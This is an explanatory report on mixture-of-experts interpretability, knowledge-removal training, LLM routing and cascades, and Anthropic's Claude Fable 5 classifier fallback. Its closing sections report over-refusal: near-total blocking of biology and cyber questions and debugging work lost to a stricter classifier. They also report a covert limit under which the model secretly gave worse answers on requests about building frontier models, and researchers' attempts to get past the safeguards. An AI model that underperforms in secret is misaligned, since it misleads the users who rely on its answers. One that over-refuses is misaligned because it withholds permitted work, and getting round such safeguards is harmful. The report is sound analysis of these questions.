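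A model can still use an image when its experts are off at image tokens, because each token's numbers pass through the layer even when no expert adds to them, and attention still carries them to the question and answer. Reading words inside a picture was an exception in all three models. With every routed expert off at image tokens, accuracy on TextVQA, which tests this skill, fell by 12 points in Qwen3-VL, 17 in Kimi-VL and 55 in Gemma-4. Ge and colleagues don't know why Gemma-4 depends so much more on its experts at image tokens.

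The vision-exclusive experts received the detailed parts of images, and their outputs were about as large as those of other experts. The most likely explanation for the ablation result is that other experts can do the same work. Ablation detects what a model depends on, so it can miss a component's ability when other components share it.

Load balancing seems to have produced most of the pattern in Kimi-VL, which uses balancing biases like DeepSeek's. Setting the biases to zero in the finished model cut the number of vision-exclusive experts from 144 to 53, and only 40 of those were among the original 144. No test score changed by more than 5 points, which is within the noise for 120 questions. There are so many image tokens that the easiest way to keep every expert in use is to spread them over experts that text rarely uses. But Kimi-VL was trained with the biases on, so the experiment can't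 show what a model trained without them would look like.

A training experiment on Qwen3-VL provides some support for the same explanation. Ge and colleagues trained the model further on text alone to see whether it would start using the unused vision experts for text. Without balancing, it made little use of them, and a balancing penalty raised their share of text selections only slightly. A balancing bias raised that share to 11.3%, close to an even share, but text prediction did not improve and vision performance barely declined.

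A different balancing rule could make the pattern disappear. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model with separate biases for text and images, which give every expert the same target share of each. If the balance were exact, no expert could meet the ten-to-one definition, regardless of what it had learned.

ExpertLens, the method described earlier for picking experts to train further, identifies 462 vision experts in Qwen3-VL, but removing them changed no test score by more than 2 points. An expert can evidently be a good place for new training even if the model doesn't depend on it now. For shrinking a model, ablation is the better guide. Ge and colleagues removed the 727 vision-exclusive experts together with the 727 least-used ones, 24% of the total, and no test score fell by more than 5 points. Removing a random 24% lowered the V* score by nearly 12 points.

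### Words, languages and subjects

The evidence for specialisation by word is fairly consistent. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that a standard mixture of experts sent them to, and got groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In the small models of *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), early layers separated common words from rare ones and deeper layers separated grammatical classes. Context also affects which experts are used. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compared the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and a programming one. The first layer of gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for both, and later layers increasingly used different ones.

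Most of the evidence about languages comes from counting how often experts are selected. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) calls an expert exclusive to a language if that language dominates its selections, which is open to the same objection as the vision-exclusive label. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) compared Hebrew and English translations of the same talks in two models with about 30 billion parameters. In the last layers, Hebrew tokens were concentrated on a few experts, while English tokens were spread more widely. Japanese showed a similar pattern. Further training on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English reduced the concentration, and test scores rose. But that training also taught the models a lot of Hebrew, which may fully explain the better scores. Concentration may still be a useful sign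 that a model has seen too little of a language.

The studies disagree most about whether experts specialise by subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three models on nine subject areas of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The gate's favoured experts overlapped by about 87% between subjects. In the layers they list, a core of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the gate's total weight. They conclude that this core handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while the remaining experts hold knowledge of particular subjects. However, they usually measured the gate at the last token of the question, which may well be the same in every subject in a multiple-choice exam. That would account for some of the overlap.

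They also tried an ablation in which masking the core in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random experts. Guessing among four options should get about 25% of answers right, but with the deep layer's core masked, the model got only about 5% of the questions it answered right. The masking seems to have broken the model's way of giving an answer, in which case the result is weak evidence about where the model keeps its knowledge.

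In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) conclude instead that experts do specialise, but in scattered collections of narrow topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, each of which a person can often describe. For every expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted when it would be selected and grouped them by meaning. The features formed an average of 11.3 groups per expert, compared with one for an expert devoted to a single subject and about 16.6 expected by chance. An expert's topics are therefore only somewhat more related than a random collection.

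One reason may again be load balancing. A balancing penalty calculated over a small batch with only a few subjects pushes tokens from one subject onto many different experts. Lasy and colleagues suggest another reason, that unrelated topics seldom occur together and so interfere less when they share an expert.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes the whole pattern to the gate's input, which is the model's numerical representation of each token. The gate gives similar scores to tokens with similar representations, and so sends them to similar sets of experts. Medical and legal texts use different experts on average because the model represents them differently, so understanding an expert is about as hard as understanding those representations. The paper compared expert use on solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition problems. Two models' solutions to the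 same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to two different problems.

The same study shows how an ablation can mislead if it is tested on only part of a model's work. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept 12 of the 32 experts in each of gpt-oss-20b's last two layers, chosen by how much the model used them on a single paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers. Testing only on prompts would have made the other 20 experts in each layer look unnecessary.

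Ternovtsii and Bilak are more optimistic about interpreting individual experts. They report that their experts have single meanings and that changing an expert changes the model's output predictably. But their experts are about as small as an expert can be, each reading one direction in the token's vector and writing one direction back. Each of K3's experts is far larger and has room for many topics.

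### Models trained to come apart

If ordinary training spreads an ability across a model, a developer can try to confine it to one part. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design, does this by having different data owners train separate experts, which the developers then merge into one model. If an owner's data changed only that owner's expert, deleting the expert removes everything the model learned from those data, but not what it learned about the same subject from anyone else's. *EMO* argues that such fixed divisions limit the whole model's performance and make it hard to adapt to a subject nobody planned for.

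Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO without subject labels, relying instead on the fact that a document usually stays on one subject. During training, the gate averages its probabilities over all of a document's tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. It then has to choose each token's eight experts from that pool. d varies at random between documents so that the finished model works with subsets of experts of many sizes. The load on the experts had to be balanced over many documents at once, because balancing it over a few would have sent each document's tokens to different experts again.

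The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The whole model scored 42.8% on MMLU and 12.0% on a test of school mathematics, while a standard mixture of experts with the same training data scored 42.4% and 13.9%. EMO's advantage appeared when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15.

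This makes it practical to run part of the model on a smaller machine. It doesn't show that anyone can delete a subject from the model, because the remaining experts might still do mathematics after the "mathematics" group is removed. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, as a future use, switching off groups of experts for risky or adult material.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each of 768 experts its own position in the list of numbers that all the chosen experts would normally add to. A language model then tried to describe what each position responded to, and the researchers tested the descriptions on other passages. The descriptions scored 0.523, compared with 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts. Copying the values at seven positions from the prompt "A right angle is 90" into "A rectangle has four" changed the predicted next word from "sides" to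 "degrees". The model's predictions were worse overall than those of the standard design, with an average error of 2.417 against 2.22, though the standard design used 3.3% more compute.

Gradient routing goes further and confines chosen knowledge to weights that the developer plans to delete. Training calculates a set of adjustments to the weights, called a gradient, and this method lets text on the chosen subject adjust only the weights set aside for it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" to identify the subject. Removal raised prediction error by 0.182 on a set of texts about hazardous biology and by 0.032 on general text, even after some retraining on virology.

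In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block. Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers temporarily set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

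On general knowledge, the model did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 to 6% less compute. The method removed more biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did, probably because unlabelled articles also contain some biology. Once the reserved weights have begun to handle biology, they tend to absorb it from unlabelled text too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. After removal, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, under 1% of the unlabelled amount.

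To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the researchers trained the model on biology again. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with a model that had never lost any. A model trained without biology or the neighbouring subjects needed the same amount. When a common method was used to suppress the knowledge after training, the model recovered it after only 13 million tokens.

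*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects, so that one training run can serve users with different permissions. Each layer has a small module for every restricted subject beside its main feed-forward block. Labels on the training text, rather than a gate, determine which module runs. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes updates the main network too. Updating the main network more often makes the model better at the subject but makes the subject harder to separate from the rest of the model. On ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so that the main network works with or without it.

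They scored removal by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same prediction error, so 1 means no loss. In a test on children's stories, general stories scored 0.94 and topics whose modules stayed on averaged 0.95. One removed topic, stories about a deadline or time limit, still scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen those stories. Most of what a model needs to predict them can be learned from other stories, and deleting a module can't remove that.

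Roland and colleagues then used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the restricted subjects in a model with 800 million parameters. Removing a subject again had nearly the same effect as leaving its data out of training, and it was harder to reverse by retraining than suppressing the subject after training. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between those trained with and without the restricted data widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. Their method produced nearly the same gaps. But they used only about half a million tokens when trying to restore a subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it.

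Behaviour may be separable in the same way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing during reinforcement learning. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, the method doubles the update and applies it only to a small, removable set of weights.

### What an inspection can certify

An inspector with access to a model's weights can certify fairly narrow claims. They can record exactly which experts ran. They can also use ablation with random controls to show that the model needs certain experts for a particular test, or that it can lose them without measurable harm on that test. This is enough to justify shrinking a model for a known job, but the operator should also repeat the safety tests afterwards, because safety behaviour can depend on a few experts.

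Nobody can yet inspect a model's experts and certify that an ability is absent. If either of two experts can do a job, switching them off one at a time won't show that either can do it. K3 has 82,432 routed experts, so switching off every pair would take about 3.4 billion tests, and some jobs will have more than two experts that can do them. Attention layers and shared experts also hold knowledge. Trying to train the ability back in is a stronger test, but it only shows how many tokens one training method needs, and cannot prove that no other method would need fewer.

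For a model with removable parts, an inspector can also check the training records to see which text was allowed to change which weights. This check is only as reliable as the labels on the text, and the largest model in these experiments is far smaller than K3. Shilov and colleagues also expect that removing parts their way, like filtering the training data, would not protect against a user who supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt.

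## Choosing a model for each request by quality and cost

A model router's choices are much easier to judge than a gate's, because the log records one model name per request and a researcher can send the same request to other models and compare the answers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 33 models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 47.9% right at a cost of $57.25, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B got 53.8% right for 20 cents. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 26.3% and Qwen3-235B only 9.2%. A company that sends both kinds of question to just one of these models will either overpay for the short factual answers or get worse answers to the hard questions.

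### The decision as a formula

For each model m in its pool, the router estimates the quality q(x, m), usually the probability that the model will answer request x correctly, and the cost c(x, m). It chooses the model with the highest value of

q(x, m) − w · c(x, m)

The price weight w sets how much the operator cares about cost. If w is 0.02, a right answer is worth 50 units of cost. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent form (1 − λ)q − λc, where λ runs from 0 (only quality counts) to 1 (only cost counts).

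Suppose a router scores each model by its chance of a right answer minus w times its cost, and picks the model with the higher score. If a cheap model costs 1 per request, a strong one costs 10, and w is 0.02, the router picks the strong model only when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.02 × 9, or 18 percentage points. On an easy request, where the chances are 95% and 98%, the cheap model scores 0.93 and the strong one 0.78, so the router picks the cheap one. On a harder request, where the chances are 30% and 70%, the scores are 0.28 and 0.50, so it picks the strong one.

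The operator knows the prices in advance, though not how long each answer will be. Quality is harder to judge because the router usually has to estimate it before any model starts to answer.

### How routers get their estimate

The simplest routers follow written rules, which need no training data and can be read by anyone. Rules work well when a plain fact about the request determines which model to use. An image has to go to a model that can read images, and a confidential file may have to stay on the company's own machines. Rules are worse at judging difficulty. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router started in September 2025 with a small classifier that labelled each request by subject and used the label to choose between a fast path and a reasoning path. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* reports that real traffic soon exposed the limits of this design. A subject label does not show whether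 a request is private, which tools it needs, or whether changing models would disrupt an agent's session. Since January 2026 the software has combined many such signals in explicit rules.

A learned predictor needs a record of how each model did on a large set of requests. Collecting about 390,000 graded answers for *LLMRouterBench* took roughly $2,800 in fees and 1,000 hours of GPU time. The most basic predictor, k-nearest neighbours, turns a new request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the most similar requests in the record, and picks the model that did best on those. Other predictors are neural networks trained on the same record.

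A router can learn from people's preferences instead of right-or-wrong labels, which helps with open-ended chat, where there may be no single right answer. RouteLLM (2024) learned from human votes to predict whether people would prefer the strong or the weak model's answer to a request. It also worked on new pairs of models without retraining, though *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that it worked less well when the new strong model outperformed the weak one on different requests than the old strong model had.

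Predictors are worth their cost when traffic is heavy and resembles their training data. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, lists unfamiliar requests and changes in the model pool among the main reasons routers fail. New models arrive every few weeks, so an operator has to keep paying to extend the training data.

Reinforcement learning suits cases where one choice affects the next, such as a session with a fixed budget. The router tries whole sequences of choices, and training rewards those that end well within the budget. Router-R1, from 2025, learned by making live calls, which costs money and can go wrong. *SeqRoute* (2026) learns from recorded sessions instead. In *MeterRouter* (2026), researchers trained a router for a team of agents on the same questions at three different prices for one model, gpt-oss-120b. At a tenth of the normal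 price, the router gave this model to the first agent on 92% of questions. At the normal price it did so on 23%, and at ten times the price it never did. Accuracy was 75.0% at the lowest price and 67.1% at the highest. For separate, unrelated requests this training has less to offer, because an operator with a good predictor can simply put the new price into the formula. (Orchestrators that call models over many steps raise further problems of their own.)

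A cascade avoids much of the problem of predicting which model a request needs by letting the cheap model answer first. A checker then accepts the answer or passes the request to the strong model. FrugalGPT (2023), the best-known early example, used a small trained model to score each answer. The checker must be cheap and accurate, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Users must also be able to wait, because some requests go through two models in turn.

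### A cascade on 1,000 requests

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per request and solves 700 of 1,000 requests. The strong model costs 10 units per request. It solves 690 of the 700 requests that the cheap model solves and 210 of the other 300, for a total of 900. The checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its cost is negligible.

The checker accepts 665 of the 700 right answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. The other 275 requests, 35 with right answers and 240 with wrong ones, go to the strong model. The total cost is 3,750, with 1,000 for the cheap model and 2,750 for the strong one, compared with 10,000 for sending everything to the strong model.

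If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with which requests the strong model can solve, the number solved is

665 + 35 × (690 ÷ 700) + 240 × (210 ÷ 300) = 665 + 34.5 + 168 ≈ 868

The cascade therefore solves about 32 fewer requests than the strong model alone. The checker accepts wrong answers to 60 requests, 42 of which the strong model would have solved. The cascade gains back about 10 requests that the cheap model solves and the strong one doesn't.

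A worse checker might accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. It would then send up 140 right answers and 150 wrong ones. The cost would rise slightly, to 3,900, but the number solved would fall to about 803.

| System | Requests sent to the strong model | Cost | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Cascade, random choice of requests to send up | 275 | 3,750 | 755 |
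| Cascade, worse checker | 290 | 3,900 | 803 |
| Cascade, original checker | 275 | 3,750 | 868 |
| Cascade, perfect checker | 300 | 4,000 | 910 |
| Strong model alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900 |

The two imperfect checkers produce almost the same bill and send almost the same number of requests to the expensive model. An operator who watches only those two figures won't notice that the checker has got worse, so they also have to grade a sample of the accepted answers. The row with random choices is a useful baseline because anyone can save money by sending fewer requests to the expensive model. A checker's benefit is only what it adds to that row's 755.

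The choice between the cascade and the strong model alone depends on how much a right answer is worth. Using the strong model alone costs 6,250 more and solves about 32 more requests, or about 190 units per additional right answer. If a right answer is worth 50 units, the cascade is the better choice. If a wrong answer could cost the company thousands, it should use the strong model for everything. The cascade also saves less when the two models' prices are closer. If the cheap model cost 5 instead of 1, the cascade would cost 7,750, saving less than a quarter of the cost of using the strong model alone.

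### What routers achieve in tests

Elaborate routers do hardly any better than simple ones. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best method averaged 77.01%, and k-nearest neighbours averaged 76.95%. On each benchmark, half of the methods came within about one percentage point of the best. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between routers that represented requests with a 7-billion-parameter model and those that used a 23-million-parameter one. An operator can therefore start with the simplest router and expect to lose very little performance.

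A router also has to beat the best single model, and some don't. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) summarises the *LLMRouterBench* results for a pool of 20 small models. Picking a model at random scored 48.8%, always using the best one scored 68.0%, and the best router scored 71.9%. RouterDC, a trained network, scored 61.3%, which is worse than always using the best model. A perfect router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever the pool has one, would have scored 91.6%.

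Using the best model for each test on every question in that test would have scored 73.1%. The best router scored close to this, so it had probably learned to tell mathematics from code but not much about individual questions.

Routing produces moderate savings. Choosing among 13 larger models, the best router in *LLMRouterBench* was 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or matched its accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. That router, Avengers-Pro, sorts requests into 64 groups and looks up which model does best on each. Avengers-Pro and the benchmark share several authors, so an independent test would be useful. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, even though it could choose GPT-5.

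Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, had found savings of a similar size. They ran 12 routers on 8,400 questions and compared each with the best model in its own pool. Most routers cost about as much as that model and were about as accurate. Two of them, vLLM's router and CARROT, cut costs by about 35% and lost less than 2% of accuracy. Another, NIRT-BERT, matched the best model's accuracy at 378% of its cost. Most routers took less than a tenth of a second to choose a model, unless they had to call an outside service first.

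In *The Routing Plateau*, the best routers scored between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below a perfect one. Part of such a gap can be luck. If ten models each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, a perfect router would appear to score 99.9%, because at least one model would almost always be right, but no real router could do better than 50%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and argues that it inflates earlier estimates of a perfect router's score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked for it on one benchmark by asking every model each question ten times and counting only majority results. The perfect router's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

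Most of the rest of the gap comes from questions that few models can answer, which made up 14% of the same benchmark and accounted for 65% of the gap. Eight routers improved by an average of only 1.24 points with over ten times as many training questions, larger encoders and full fine-tuning. The text of a request may not contain enough information to predict which model will get it right. Lu, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the router the beginnings of the models' answers, which would make it more like a cascade and add some of the same cost and delay.

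### Paying for the strongest model anyway

A router can be accurate and still waste money. On RouterBench, a 2024 benchmark with 11 models, a perfect router that picks the cheapest adequate model would send fewer than 20% of requests to GPT-4, the most expensive one. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that existing routers sent more requests to GPT-4 as the spending limit rose, and several eventually sent it nearly all of them.

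The routers in this study don't use a price weight. They choose the model with the highest predicted quality among those under the limit, so once GPT-4 is affordable its price no longer counts against it. Predicted quality has two parts:

S(x, m) = average score of model m + adjustment for request x

On 94.7% of RouterBench requests, at least two affordable models with different prices gave equally good results. The adjustment should decide such cases, but it is usually small and noisy, and the average favours the strong model. Lai and colleagues tested this on four kinds of router. When they kept only the averages, three of the four favoured the more expensive of two equally good models 93% to 99% of the time. With only the adjustments, these three did so 46% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. The fourth kind, a classifier trained to name the winning model, favoured expensive models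 much less, because its averages don't consistently follow ability or price.

Their remedy, EquiRouter, trains on pairs of models and learns to rank the one with the better answer higher, or the cheaper one if both answers are equally good. On four benchmarks it matched the strongest model's quality at 78% to 95% of that model's cost, while most rival routers failed to match that quality at any cost on at least one benchmark. When Lai and colleagues removed the preference for cheaper models, costs rose by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the design, such as learning to compare models instead of scoring them one at a time.

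### Misleading words and requests that fit no model

Routers that choose among specialists can also fail when they match requests to specialists by vocabulary. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that this invites a mistake human experts make when they apply sound methods to a problem that only looks like one from their own field. Mars's examples include the physicists who modelled financial markets before the crash of 2008. Similarly, the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" sounds like computing, so a router may send it to a computing specialist even if the user means a cargo net. The specialist will then write a fluent answer about network traffic, in a confident tone that gives the user no warning of the mistake.

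If a better specialist exists, Mars suggests running more than one specialist and looking for disagreement. If none exists, the router needs a way to decline. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. It treats the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model as its clearest case, but those experts mostly don't specialise by subject. Its argument therefore fits routers that choose between whole models or services better.

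*RouterArena* reworded questions with paraphrases, synonyms and typing errors, and measured how often each router still chose the same model. Commercial routers and several academic ones often switched. This shows that routers are sensitive to wording, but not how often that sensitivity leads to a wrong answer, because a switch does no harm if both models would have answered correctly.

Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a router that can decline. A small model scores how well the request matches a written description of each of K specialists. The router then calculates the gap between the highest score and the median score, and uses the top specialist only if

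gap > c₀ + c₁ ln K

If no specialist's description matches the request closely enough to pass the threshold, the request goes to a general model. The constants c₀ and c₁ come from a sample of off-topic requests, so adding a specialist requires no retraining. The threshold has to rise with K because comparing more descriptions makes it more likely that one will resemble an unrelated request by chance.

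A fixed threshold can let through many off-topic requests with little effect on overall accuracy. Srun and colleagues set one for 3 specialists and kept it as they added more. With 14 specialists, it let through 34% to 68% of off-topic requests, depending on the scoring model. The rising threshold caught 28 to 40 percentage points more of these requests, but sent 1 to 5 points fewer of the others to the right specialist. Its overall accuracy was only about 2 to 5 points higher because most of the test requests did belong to a specialist.

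The off-topic requests in this test were mostly about banking and everyday matters, while the specialists covered academic subjects such as astronomy and anatomy. The requests shared little vocabulary with those subjects, so the test leaves out the hard case that Mars describes. A second test, with nine medical specialties as the specialists, came closer to that case. It is much harder to tell overlapping specialties apart than to recognise that a question isn't medical. The best of the small scoring models rejected 92% of the non-medical questions but sent only 63% of the medical ones to the right specialty.

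### Routers in ChatGPT and commercial services

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a built-in router that chose among the company's own models. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported the angry response within days. OpenAI had also angered users by removing its older models from ChatGPT without notice, so old conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also added a menu of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes that let users overrule the router.

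In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router from its Free and Go plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a December 11 release note announcing the end of automatic switching to reasoning models on these plans, whose users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a second-hand summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred a quick answer to a better one. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

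Reasoning models are both slower and more expensive, so it is hard to tell how much of this decision was about speed and how much about money. But the formula leaves out waiting time. In *LLMRouterBench*, two models with similar accuracy and cost took 262 and 32 seconds to respond. A router for a chat product should therefore also subtract a penalty for delay.

OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Mills reported in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) that by August 2026 the leading laboratories offered menus for choosing a model or a level of intelligence for each task.

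Routing has gone further in services for developers. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a company post of November 18, 2026, describes a router that chooses among more than 40 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. A developer writes "auto" in place of a model's name. The router first removes the models that can't handle the request, for example because it includes an image or needs certain tools. It then ranks the rest by estimated quality and picks one based on whether the developer asked for quality, low cost or a balance of the two. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it.

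Microsoft's router also takes account of earlier turns in a conversation. Providers cache their processing of the text so far, which makes the next call to the same model cheaper and faster. Switching models loses this advantage, so a model with a lower list price can cost more in the middle of a long session. A new option, still in preview, keeps the current model while its cache is likely to be available and its estimated quality is close to that of the alternatives. Microsoft expects this to reduce cost and delay. An earlier version of the router, which used only OpenAI models, ranked second in *RouterArena* on the combined score for accuracy and cost, and ninth on consistency when prompts were reworded.

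In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion. Mills attributes the demand for routing to the cost of frontier models and to companies' wish to control which providers see their data. OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May. Its customers can pick a model by name instead of using the automatic router, which did badly in *LLMRouterBench*. Li, Zhang and colleagues used OpenRouter this way to reach most of the larger models in their study.

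## Sending risky requests to a different model

A router can also deliberately choose a weaker model for safety. Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. The company had trained a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it released it in two forms with the same weights. A small group of vetted organisations got Claude Mythos 5, while everyone got access to Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and can stop Fable from answering. When that happens in the apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

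### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, Anthropic listed three areas that the classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity check. A probe, a small detector that reads Fable's internal computations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so a web page that Claude opens can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing risky, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

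In the apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

When a developer's program calls the model directly, a blocked request goes to another model only if the developer has asked for fallback. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that the blocked request otherwise returns a refusal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal has the status code for success, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Developers have to include fallback in each request because no setting turns it on for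 a whole account, and they can easily forget requests from retry buttons or sub-agents. If one agent in a team gets a refusal, only that agent moves to Opus, so the team may finish the job with two different models. A log that records only the requested model will then be wrong.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic reported at launch that fallback happened in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It is also an average across all users. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of its tasks, while another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

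Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then sends to the other model

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 harmful requests

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 harmless requests

The classifier correctly labels 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it misses 10 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Only 9% of the requests it flags are harmful, because harmless requests are 999 times as common.

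A stricter classifier that caught 99.9% of harmful requests but flagged 5% of harmless ones would stop 9 more harmful requests and divert 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 for each extra harmful request stopped. It is worth using only if a missed request does more than 4,440 times as much damage as an unnecessary fallback. That is easy to believe of help with a biological weapon, but not of help with a minor software flaw that other models can also find. A user who gets an answer from Opus loses less than one who gets a refusal, so an operator can accept more false alarms with fallback than with refusals.

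Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms from Fable 5's classifiers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it made the "safety margin", the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The miss rate is harder to state because attackers, unlike ordinary users, adapt to the classifier. Anthropic reports that a public contest to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 drew about 100,000 attempts, of which two succeeded, each on a single task. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's own cybersecurity safeguards, it got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task.

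On June 12 the US government put export controls on the models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable's scores before and after the change on Mercor's own benchmarks. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on debugging from the records of running software and from 61.33% to 59.33% on connecting software systems, and it hardly changed on professional-services work. Debugging probably fell most because looking for the cause of a fault resembles looking for a weakness to exploit.

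The second change went the other way. Fable had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Unlike a looser threshold, a better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic's evidence that the new classifier doesn't let more through is less exact than the 85% figure. It checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends.

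### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable also had a safeguard that Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card. It applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure. Fable answered these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic limited the quality of the answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

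Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. He objected less to the visible filters, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

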